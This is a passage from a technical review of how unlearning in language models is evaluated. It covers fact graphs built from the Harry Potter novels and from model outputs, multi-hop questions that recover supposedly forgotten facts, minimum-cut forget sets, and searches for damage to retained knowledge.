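Whether to delete shared facts from a test depends on the aim of unlearning. A model retrained without the forget text would still learn them from the retain text, so the retraining standard doesn't require the model to forget them. Deep unlearning may require it, because a shared fact can be part of a supporting path to a fact that should be forgotten. For example, if a woman's marriage appears in both texts and her husband's address appears only in the retain text, someone could still work out where she lives. HANKER would delete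 the marriage from its list, and because it tests each fact separately, it wouldn't test for this inference even if the marriage stayed.

### A graph of the Harry Potter novels

Wang and colleagues built a reference graph that does include such paths. They built it from the full English text of the seven Harry Potter novels, which is probably in models' pretraining data, so they didn't need to plant anything.

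The researchers used two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to build the graph. One model listed the entities, and the researchers merged different names for the same character, such as Lily Evans and Lily Potter. Without this step, a path could break off where the author switches names. The same model then extracted relations chapter by chapter, and the second model checked each chapter and the first model's results for anything missing.

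When a general relation, such as *sibling of*, and a more specific one, such as *sister of*, linked the same two characters, the researchers kept the specific one if the text supported it. They also added relations that the novels only imply. For example, if the graph contained (Arthur, father of, Ron), they could add the inverse, that Ron is Arthur's child. They recorded which facts supported each addition.

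Each book yielded 179 to 386 entities and 510 to 1,174 triples. After duplicates were merged, the whole graph had 1,862 entities and 4,122 triples.

Choosing the text avoids two of the main gaps in a public knowledge base. Minor characters don't have to meet a notability test, and researchers can choose relations that fit the story instead of using a fixed list. The list will still leave out facts that don't fit into triples.

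Because the graph describes the novels rather than what a model remembers of them, Wang and colleagues turned the triples into multiple-choice questions and kept those that Qwen3.5 27B or Gemma 4 31B answered correctly with enough calibrated confidence. For each possible target, they collected the paths between its subject and object, and a judge model discarded any whose facts didn't jointly support the target. They also discarded any path containing a fact that the model under test didn't know. For each model, they then chose as targets the 100 known facts with the most remaining paths.

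### Scoring the paths

The path-based score measures how much unlearning weakens these paths. Wang and colleagues first rate each path P by the model's lowest calibrated confidence in any of its facts, which they call C(P). They then compare the ratings before and after unlearning:

path score = 1, if the model now gets any fact on the path wrong or answers "Unknown";

path score = (C before − C after) / C before, otherwise.

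They average the path scores for each target, then average over the targets.

Suppose a model had confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 in the two facts about Arthur. If these fall to 0.6 and 0.7, the path's rating drops from 0.8 to 0.6, and its score is 0.25. If the model now gives the wrong answer to one of the questions about Molly, that path scores 1, and the average for the target is 0.625. A path's score is negative if its rating rises. For example, a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a score of −0.8.

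The jump to 1 makes the score sensitive to small differences near the point where the model changes its answer. A fact that falls from 0.90 to 0.45 gives its path a score of 0.5 if it is the weakest on the path and still the top answer. If another option has a probability of 0.46, the path scores 1 instead. The score also leaves out the target, the fact the model was supposed to forget, so a high score alone doesn't show that the model has lost it.

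### Breaking every path at the lowest cost

A researcher can break every path to the target fact by training the model to forget one supporting fact on each. Wang and colleagues look for the least harmful choice of facts using a minimum cut. A cut is a set of facts whose removal leaves no route from the target's subject to its object, and the minimum cut is the one with the lowest total weight. They weight each fact by the model's confidence in it, assuming that forgetting a fact does more harm when the model is more confident in it.

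Suppose that the paths from Ron to Ginny have these weights:

| Path | Link to Ron | Link to Ginny |
|---|---|---|
| Through Arthur | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Through Molly | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Through Fred | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The minimum cut takes the weaker link from each row, with a total weight of 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.50 = 2.00. Unlearning then has to remove three supporting facts instead of six, as well as the target. When paths overlap, cutting the weakest link in each path isn't always the best choice. If three paths share one fact with a weight of 0.90, and each also has its own fact with a weight of 0.40, removing the shared fact gives a total weight of 0.90, compared with 1.20 for removing the other three.

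A computer can find a minimum cut quickly, even in a large graph, because each path is a simple chain. But this method loses some precision, because combining several valid paths can create new routes that join the start of one to the end of another, and the cut has to break these too, even if they don't support the target. Confidence is also a rough guide to harm, because a model may be unsure of a fact that many users ask about.

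When Wang and colleagues used every supporting fact they had found, the forget set for Qwen contained 616 facts. The cut reduced it to 236, including the 100 targets. For Gemma, the cut reduced the set from 639 facts to 232. They found the cuts by searching each model and took the paths for the score from the reference graph.

### What the cut achieved, and at what cost

The table shows two of the five unlearning methods that Wang and colleagues tested, gradient ascent and a version of negative preference optimisation (NPO) that also trains on a retain set. Local consistency is the share of neighbouring facts on which the model gave the same answer as before unlearning. The last column gives the share of correct answers on BBH, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks.

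| Model and method | Facts to forget | Path-based score | Local consistency | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before unlearning | – | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| | All supporting facts | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| | Minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Qwen, NPO with retain set | Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| | All supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.882 |
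| | Minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.886 |
| Gemma, before unlearning | – | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.814 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| | All supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |
| Gemma, NPO with retain set | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| | All supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |
| | Minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |

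The perfect score for Gemma comes from a broken model. After gradient ascent on all the supporting facts, it changed its answer to every neighbouring question and failed every reasoning task. Its score on the general exam MMLU fell only from 0.760 to 0.738. MMLU was scored by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the listed answers, while the reasoning tasks required it to write an answer, so Gemma had probably kept most of its knowledge but lost the ability to produce usable text.

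The minimum cut avoided this collapse and scored higher than training on the targets alone, for all five methods and both models. On Qwen, it kept most of the benefit of removing all the supporting facts, but it damaged neighbouring facts more than training on the targets alone did, for every method. The average gain over training on the targets alone was larger on Gemma (0.22) than on Qwen (0.16), but the final scores were lower on Gemma (0.49 to 0.70) than on Qwen (0.88 to 0.94).

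More than half of the minimum cut's apparent advantage on Qwen came from its larger forget set. Wang and colleagues tested this by enlarging the targets-only forget set from 100 to 236 examples, presumably by restating the same targets. The advantage, averaged over the five methods, fell from 0.16 to 0.07. It didn't disappear for any method, so the choice of facts also matters.

Because the score is an average, a method can score high and still leave some paths intact. Qwen had about 32 paths per target in the reference graph, and a method would score 0.926 if it broke all but two or three of them and left those at full strength. The published scores don't show how many targets lost every path.

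When the researchers used LoRA instead of updating all of Qwen's parameters, training on the targets alone gave three of the five methods negative scores, meaning that on average the model had become more confident in the facts that supported the targets. The minimum cut raised all five scores, though one remained slightly below zero.

### How complete is the graph?

The best evidence on coverage comes from comparing the reference graph with the supporting paths found by searching the models. The search relied on each model's answers and internal activity, and did not use the graph.

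| | Qwen3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Usable paths from the reference graph | 3,197 | 2,794 |
| Usable paths from searching the model | 2,618 | 1,376 |
| Targets with at least one path from the search | 96% | 93% |

The search found 82 per cent as many paths as the graph for Qwen and 49 per cent as many for Gemma. These figures don't show how complete either list is, because Wang and colleagues don't say how many paths were in both. If all 2,618 paths the search found for Qwen were also in the graph, the graph might be nearly complete, but if only half were, it would have missed 1,309 paths that the model could supply.

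The choice of targets also favours the graph, which supplies paths for all of them because the researchers picked the facts with the most paths in it. For a fact about a minor character, the graph might list one path or none, and the experiment provides little evidence of how many a model would have.

Widening the set of targets gives some idea of what happens when coverage falls. With the minimum cut on Qwen, the score averaged over the five methods was 0.99 for the top 50 targets, 0.92 for the top 100 and 0.73 for the top 200. If the results for the first 100 stayed the same, the next 100 must have averaged about 0.54. Lower coverage may explain part of the drop, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but the forget set also grew. The drop also varied widely by method. Between 50 and 200 targets, gradient ascent fell from 0.99 to 0.84, while SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, fell from nearly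 1.00 to 0.49.

The graph may not contain every fact in the novels. The second model saw the first one's work when checking it, so their results aren't independent and can't be used to estimate how many facts both missed. The Books collection in MUSE is also based on Harry Potter, and HANKER extracted 41,123 triples from its forget text, ten times as many as in Wang and colleagues' graph. Even if only 61 per cent are accurate, about 25,000 remain. Many of these may be trivial or repeat the same fact under different names, but the difference shows how much the size of a list depends on the extraction method.

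Even a perfect list of the facts in the novels would not include everything a model knows about Harry Potter. Wang and colleagues note that models may have learned from "the novels or related material", which could include film scripts, fan wikis and fan fiction. The 2016 play *Harry Potter and the Cursed Child*, for example, gives Voldemort a daughter, Delphi, who appears in none of the seven novels. Fan fiction adds thousands of marriages and children that contradict the books, and a model may have learned some of these as false triples. A path through any triple that comes only from this other material would be missing from the reference graph. The search of the models could have found such paths, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many it found.

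## Can the model itself supply the list?

Instead of using outside sources, researchers can also ask the model what it knows before unlearning. If they ask an open question, such as a request to describe Arthur Weasley, the answer may mention his wife Molly, and the next question can be about her. A yes-or-no question about Arthur can't add Molly to a list that lacks her. A list built from open questions can include people who have no Wikipedia page and relations that Wikidata lacks, as long as they come up in the model's answers.

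### From a name to a graph

Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, describe a program that builds such a list for any entity a model should forget. With Stephen King as the starting point, or seed, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a set of questions about King and answers them. The prompt suggests ten topics, including his connections to other people and works, lesser-known facts and controversies.
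2. A language model splits the answers into triples, such as (Stephen King, wrote, *The Shining*). Where possible it writes each fact in both directions, so that the graph also contains (*The Shining*, written by, Stephen King).
3. The program repeats both steps for the entities it has just found. It works breadth-first, dealing with everything one step away from King before moving on to anything two steps away.
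4. The model rates how relevant each triple is to King on a scale from 0 to 10, and the program drops generic or irrelevant ones, such as a link to "books".
5. The program asks the model whether two names mean the same thing, such as "Stephen King" and "Stephen Edwin King", and merges them if the model is confident that they do.

Hu and colleagues built GPTKB in much the same way and reached millions of entities from a single person. Shah and colleagues keep each graph small by making every layer a fixed fraction α of the one before. If the first layer has b₀ nodes, a graph that continues for d more layers has

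N = b₀ × (1 − α^(d+1)) / (1 − α)

nodes. With α at 0.8, the graphs for the famous people in RWKU had an average of 57.6 nodes at depth 1, 103.7 at depth 2 and 140.5 at depth 3. These figures fit the formula exactly if 57.6 is b₀, because the next two layers then add 46.1 and 36.9. Such a perfect fit suggests that the limit determined the size of the graphs, rather than how much the model knew about each person. However many layers the program added, the total would stay below 57.6 / 0.2, or 288 nodes.

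Building a graph takes between 228 and 1,942 calls to a model, but researchers need to do this only once for each model and entity. They can then use the graph to test any number of unlearning methods.

The program writes questions by following routes through the graph. A one-hop question asks who wrote *The Shining*. A two-hop question asks who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance, and a three-hop question might describe Torrance as the winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel instead of naming him. Shah and colleagues sampled 100 routes of each kind and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly before unlearning, where "correctly" means in agreement with the graph, which came from the same model.

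### Longer questions recover more

Shah and colleagues tested 12 unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of them. ULD trains an assistant model on the forget set and subtracts the assistant's scores for each possible next word from the original model's. The task vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then subtracts the resulting parameter changes from the original model's parameters. In-context unlearning leaves the model unchanged and adds a prompt telling it that it no longer knows about the person.

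| Method | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Facts to keep, one hop away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 | 98.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 19.3 | 23.8 | 31.2 | 44.6 |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 16.2 | 22.9 | 30.7 | 47.1 |
| In-context unlearning | 14.7 | 19.2 | 28.5 | 34.2 |
| ULD | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 | 74.2 |
| Task vector | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 | 77.2 |
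| Average of all 12 methods | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 61.7 |

For every method, the model answered more of the two-hop questions than of the one-hop questions, and even more of the three-hop questions. The trend is steeper when measured against the accuracy of the untouched model, which did worst on three-hop questions. On average, the model kept 20 per cent of its original accuracy on one-hop questions, 28 per cent on two-hop questions and 40 per cent on three-hop questions. Two other models, from Microsoft and IBM, showed the same pattern. Replacing a name in the middle of a two-hop question with an alias raised the average by another 2.4 points.

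Shah and colleagues averaged three runs, each of which unlearned 1 per cent of RWKU's 200 targets. That is two people per run, so these averages cover six people at most.

The pattern doesn't hold for every model either. After NPO, the Llama model that Dahal and colleagues tested also did better on multi-hop questions than on direct ones, but their Mistral model failed almost all questions of both kinds.

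Shah and colleagues also checked whether their test ranks the 12 methods in the same order as older benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. For how much the model had forgotten, the correlation was 0.87 with RWKU and 0.79 with TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. These two figures leave out a minus sign, which arises because a high score is good in one test and bad in the other. For how much other knowledge survived, the correlation was 0.75 with RWKU and 0.58 with TOFU. The paper gives a p-value below 0.01 for the 0.58 correlation, but with only 11 methods to compare on TOFU, the usual test gives about 0.06.

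The agreement with RWKU is reassuring, but it also means the new test adds little for anyone who only wants to rank methods. The new test made unlearning look more successful than RWKU did for 11 of the 12 methods. After gradient ascent, for example, the model kept 27 per cent of its starting score on the new questions and 51 per cent on RWKU's. The scores aren't strictly comparable, since RWKU gives partial credit and includes questions designed to draw out hidden answers. But the evidence for the paper's claim that older benchmarks create an illusion of success comes from the contrast between short and long questions, not from a comparison of the two tests.

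### Why might longer questions still work?

Shah and colleagues suggest that unlearning mostly disrupts the route a model uses for direct questions. They used a technique called PatchScopes to see what each of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B encodes. PatchScopes takes a prompt of the form "cat is cat, table is table, X is" and replaces X with the hidden state from one layer. The word the model produces next indicates what the hidden state stood for.

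The researchers compared a direct question, who wrote *The Shining*, with a longer one, who wrote the book with Jack Torrance. For the direct question, "Stephen King" appeared in the middle layers. For the longer one, *The Shining* appeared in layers 1 to 11 and King in layers 12 to 32. After unlearning, the model almost completely failed to reach King from the direct question, but both steps of the longer one still worked. On this account, unlearning damages the middle layers, and the model answers the longer question using later ones.

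The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one pair of questions, which the researchers picked because unlearning had worked on the short one and failed on the long one. They leave a quantitative analysis to others. Layers 12 to 32 include much of the middle of the model, so the two routes aren't clearly separate. PatchScopes shows where a name can be read but doesn't show which layers the answer depends on. To find that out, someone would have to disturb only the middle layers, or only the late ones, and see which questions fail.

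A simpler explanation may be that the model goes straight from the hotel to King without passing through the novel. Longer questions contain more clues, and "Jack Torrance" and "Overlook Hotel" probably appear near King's name in thousands of texts. If the model does take this direct route, unlearning has weakened one association and left several others in place. Asking the one-hop question of which author people associate with the Overlook Hotel would help distinguish the two explanations.

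### What the model leaves out

To see how much their graphs contained, Shah and colleagues searched them for the facts behind the questions in two existing benchmarks. They found matches for 10,256 of RWKU's 13,131 probes (78 per cent) and 2,636 of TOFU's 4,000 questions (66 per cent). They counted partial matches, so one book title was enough for a question that asks for all of an author's books.

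The model had learned most of the facts missing from its own list. It learned about TOFU's fictitious authors through fine-tuning, and RWKU contains only questions that Llama 3 8B, a slightly earlier version of the same model, could answer. The list missed about a third of TOFU's questions, even though the researchers knew exactly which facts the model had been fine-tuned on.

Larger graphs would not have closed the gap, because coverage stopped rising at an average of 143 nodes for RWKU and 36 for TOFU. This makes sense, since the program expands from King to his books and their characters, while many of the missed questions are about the central person.

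The 78 per cent for RWKU is probably higher than it would be for a typical set of facts, because RWKU's questions come from the Wikipedia pages of very famous people, and models readily repeat such facts. More than half of the probes reword other questions or ask them indirectly, so the share of separate facts could differ from the share of probes. Shah and colleagues don't give the proportion of facts in their graphs that RWKU lacks, which would show how much a list from Wikipedia misses.

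Kim and colleagues tried a more thorough method, CONFS, which asks the model five times to recall all it can about a person. GPT-4o turns the answers into triples, and CONFS then asks follow-up questions about details, such as the publication year of a book the model mentioned. They tested this on 20 of the fictional authors in TOFU, using the 400 planted questions and answers about them as the correct list. CONFS produced 300 questions and recovered 38 per cent of the planted answers. The follow-up questions raised the figure only from 34.5 to 37.5 per cent before a final check.

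Much of the reason that result is so far below the 66 per cent of Shah and colleagues is the counting. Kim and colleagues counted a planted answer as found only if a single question covered all of it. For example, one answer gives an author's full name, Rajeev Majumdar, and his birthplace, Dhaka, Bangladesh. CONFS had separate questions about the city and the country, so the answer counted as missed. In more than half of the missed cases, the list contained at least one part of the answer. Counting these as found would raise the figure to at least 69 per cent, close to that of Shah and colleagues, although the two groups used different versions of Llama.

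The same ambiguity affects any test that compares triples. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) calls its check of planted facts "diagnostic rather than a complete semantic gold standard", because two programs can break one fact into different triples. In that work, a small model produced valid triples for 98 per cent of 4,005 examples, but a valid triple can still leave out half of a sentence.

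### A circular difficulty

The list also changes each time someone builds it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this but don't report how much their scores would vary from one graph to another. The variation could be large, since each of GPTKB's repeated runs on Vannevar Bush missed many of the facts that other runs produced. Two laboratories could test the same method on the same model with largely different questions. Merging several runs or publishing the finished graph would reduce the problem.

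Shah and colleagues describe a harder, chicken-and-egg problem. They show that unlearning has failed by getting a model to reveal what it still knows, but they can do this only for knowledge they drew out beforehand. Drawing out knowledge is easy for Stephen King but much harder for specialised topics such as new protein compounds or cybersecurity threats, where models give inconsistent answers. These topics are among the things developers most want to remove. If a fact never comes up before unlearning, nobody writes a question about it, so its survival afterwards can't lower the method's score.

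An outsider doesn't always face the same difficulty. A woman's former husband may already suspect that she lives on a certain street, and the model may confirm this even if it would never generate the address on its own. Experiments by Gekhman and colleagues suggest this is possible, since some models ranked a correct answer above every wrong one without producing it in 1,000 attempts.

Asking the model can't reveal where a fact came from either. MUSE, one of the benchmarks Shah and colleagues tried, requires a model to forget the Harry Potter novels but keep what it learned from a fan wiki. The two sources overlap, and the model's answers don't show which one a fact came from. Shah and colleagues had to use an outside list, taking their starting entities from MUSE's questions and from the names that appear most often in the books.

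After gradient ascent, the model scored zero on MUSE's tests of forgotten text and knowledge, but on the new test it still answered 9 per cent of the one-hop questions and 26 per cent of the three-hop ones. It also scored zero on MUSE's test of the knowledge it should have kept, yet it answered 66 per cent of the new test's questions about nearby facts. These scores are hard to reconcile unless the two tests require very different kinds of answer, so the model's higher scores on forgotten facts are not clearly a success for the new test.

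When researchers use an incomplete list for the unlearning itself, the model mostly retains the missing facts. In the run where Kim and colleagues applied gradient ascent only to facts the model had learned, the forget set contained half of what they had taught it about each of 20 invented authors. The average probability of the right answer fell from almost 1 to 0.312 for that half, but only to 0.624 for the other half. It was 0.658 for unrelated authors, so gradient ascent damaged the omitted facts only slightly more than it damaged unrelated ones.

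### Answers that the model made up

A list drawn from a model also contains claims the model made up. Shah and colleagues check whether the model can answer a question before unlearning. This removes some of the made-up claims, because the model may give a different answer the next time, but it can't remove those the model repeats.

Kim and colleagues use a stricter version of the same idea. They put each question to the model five more times, and a smaller program estimates how likely each new answer is to contradict the listed one. If these estimates average 0.7 or more, they drop the question. This cut the list from 757 questions to 300 and raised the share that matched a planted fact from 23 to 43 per cent. The other 57 per cent included fragments of planted answers, such as Majumdar's country on its own, as well as inventions, because both counted as mismatches.

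Unstable inventions that are not caught can inflate an unlearning score, the way listed facts do when the model never knew them. Any further training may change these inventions, and the test then counts each change as successful unlearning.

Invented facts in a forget set add to the damage, as do other facts the model never learned. Kim and colleagues had a model write question-and-answer pairs about the authors in a single pass, and 91 per cent of the pairs fell outside the planted facts. Unlearning with these pairs raised the loss on other authors' facts (a measure of how improbable the right answers are under the model) by 3.53, from 0.45. With the CONFS list, the loss rose by only 0.11. CONFS had a much smaller advantage for real celebrities. For ten people from RWKU, gradient ascent reduced the score on fill-in-the-blank questions to 0.106 with CONFS and to 0.109 with the kind of text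 RWKU uses.

Kim and colleagues deliberately keep invented claims that the model repeats, because it would still output them to users. Someone regularly and falsely accused of a crime in a chatbot's answers has at least as much reason to want the claim removed as someone whose real address appears in them. But removing a repeated invented claim doesn't show whether the method can remove what the model learned from a real document, so it would be better to report results for the two separately.

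### Searching for damage

A fixed list can also miss harm to knowledge that the model should have kept. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looks for "knowledge holes". These are sensible questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though it wasn't meant to forget the answers.

They started with questions close to the forgotten material. A program took four keywords from each of 50 harmful texts, on topics such as drugs and weapons, and wrote a harmless question about each keyword. A text about mixing explosives might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. Removing unsuitable questions left 161, which they call the adjacent set. For a method called RMU, which removes knowledge of hazardous biology by disturbing the model's internal activations, they made a similar set of 105 questions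 from biology papers.

Ko and colleagues then searched more widely with reinforcement learning. A second language model writes a question, the unlearned model answers it, and a judge gives a reward from 0, for an invalid question, to 10, for a valid question with a gibberish answer. The question writer gets extra reward for variety so that it doesn't keep repeating one question that works. They collected every question that earned a 10 during this training, which came to 1,627 for RMU. Filtering out invalid questions and those that overlapped with the forgotten material left 359, and a check for variety left 75. They call this the latent set.

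The table shows how many answers scored 1 out of 10, the lowest possible score, after unlearning. Before unlearning, no more than 1 per cent of the answers in any set scored that low. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on mismatched answers, and GAKL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other answers. MT-Bench is a general test of written answers, scored out of 10, and MMLU is the multiple-choice exam that other unlearning studies use.

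| Method | Adjacent set | Latent set | MT-Bench, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 6.70, 5.08 | 0.535, 0.512 |
| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 6.70, 5.49 | 0.535, 0.516 |
| NPO with retain set | 31.7% | 82.3% | 6.70, 6.04 | 0.535, 0.536 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 7.26, 6.96 | 0.585, 0.574 |

The figures for the latent set are weak evidence of how common such failures are. Ko and colleagues kept only the questions that had already produced gibberish, so one would expect a failure rate near 100 per cent. RMU failed on 74 of 75 questions (98.7 per cent). The latent set does show that these failures exist and that a program can find hundreds of them, on subjects as far from drugs and weapons as cooking and folklore.

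The adjacent set gives a fairer measure of the damage because its questions were ready before anyone had seen the unlearned models' answers. The most striking case is RMU, which seemed almost harmless on MMLU and MT-Bench, yet the model gave the worst possible answer to nearly half of the harmless biology questions. For LLMU, though, a fixed test also detected the damage, as the MT-Bench score fell by about a quarter.

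The damage also came late. After 600 steps of LLMU, the model still gave harmful answers 4 per cent of the time and failed on only 0.6 per cent of the adjacent questions. By step 740 it no longer gave harmful answers, but it failed on 38.5 per cent of those questions. Even at step 400, when the adjacent set showed almost no damage, the search could find questions with an average score of 1.7.

Most of these experiments used LoRA. When Ko and colleagues instead updated all the parameters with LLMU, at a lower learning rate, the failure rates were about 24 per cent on the adjacent set and 61 per cent on the latent set, and the MT-Bench result hardly changed. The scores varied widely between runs. Ko and colleagues report a p-value of 0.016 for the drop on the adjacent set, but they appear to have treated nine sets of answers from three models as nine independent results.

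It is less certain that the models lost *knowledge*. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GAKL model repeated the word "here" over and over, but this doesn't show that it had forgotten anything about mushrooms. The small changes in MMLU scores suggest that these models kept most of their knowledge but lost the ability to write it out in response to certain questions. Testing the same facts with multiple-choice questions would show whether the models still had the knowledge.

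Ko and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by adding the questions they had found to the training. One version restored the answers to the adjacent questions but brought back harmful answers in 10 per cent of cases. Another version brought back harmful answers in 90 per cent. They then added the failures to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start, three times. Each time, a new search found new questions, and the model gave the lowest-scoring answer to between 87 and 95 per cent of them. A list of one unlearned model's failures is therefore a poor guide to the failures of the next model.

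This kind of search works without a list of facts because a judge can recognise gibberish without having the right answer. Researchers can't simply use the same method to look for knowledge that has survived unlearning. A program that rewards questions for revealing a woman's address, for example, needs the real address to check the answers against. Otherwise it will also reward questions that lead the model to make up a plausible address.

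### Combining the sources

Public knowledge bases and models leave out different things:

| Kind of fact that the model holds | In a public knowledge base? | In a list drawn from the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Well-documented, but the model doesn't mention it | Usually | No |
| About a person with no public entry | No | If the model mentions it |
| Uses a relation that the knowledge base lacks, such as a hobby | No | If the model mentions it |
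| False, but the model repeats it consistently | Rarely | If the model mentions it |
| Undocumented, and the model doesn't mention it | No | No |

When lists are drawn from models, each model also gets its own questions, which makes it hard to compare two models. Nobody knows how much such a list leaves out. Jiang and colleagues give this uncertainty as a reason for building their lists from the forget text, since they can at least check that every triple in the graph has a question.

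Each source can add facts that the others lack, so it makes sense to merge them and question the model about everything on the merged list. Wang and colleagues had two lists of supporting paths, one from the Harry Potter novels, checked against the model's answers, and one from searching the model, but they did not merge them. For Qwen3.5 27B, the merged list would have contained between 3,197 and 5,815 paths, depending on how much the two lists overlapped.

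Merging the two lists could also uncover links that are in neither. If the model's open answers supplied further entities, the search Wei and colleagues designed could test links to those as well. Suppose Molly Weasley is missing from the knowledge base, but the model mentions her when asked about Arthur. The program could then ask the model whether Molly is Ron's mother and whether she is Ginny's, even if its description of her mentioned neither child.

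A merged list would still need several wordings for each fact. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined unlearned models that seemed to match a retrained model when tested with the wordings used for training. With new wordings, their loss on the supposedly forgotten facts averaged 2.82 nats lower than that of a model that had never learned them, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high. Methods such as gradient ascent and NPO mostly suppressed the wordings they had trained on, and 77 to 87 per cent of the models they produced failed this check.

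Even a merged list would inflate the score if researchers used it for both the removal and the test. A researcher with three sources could instead use two for the removal and save the third for the test.
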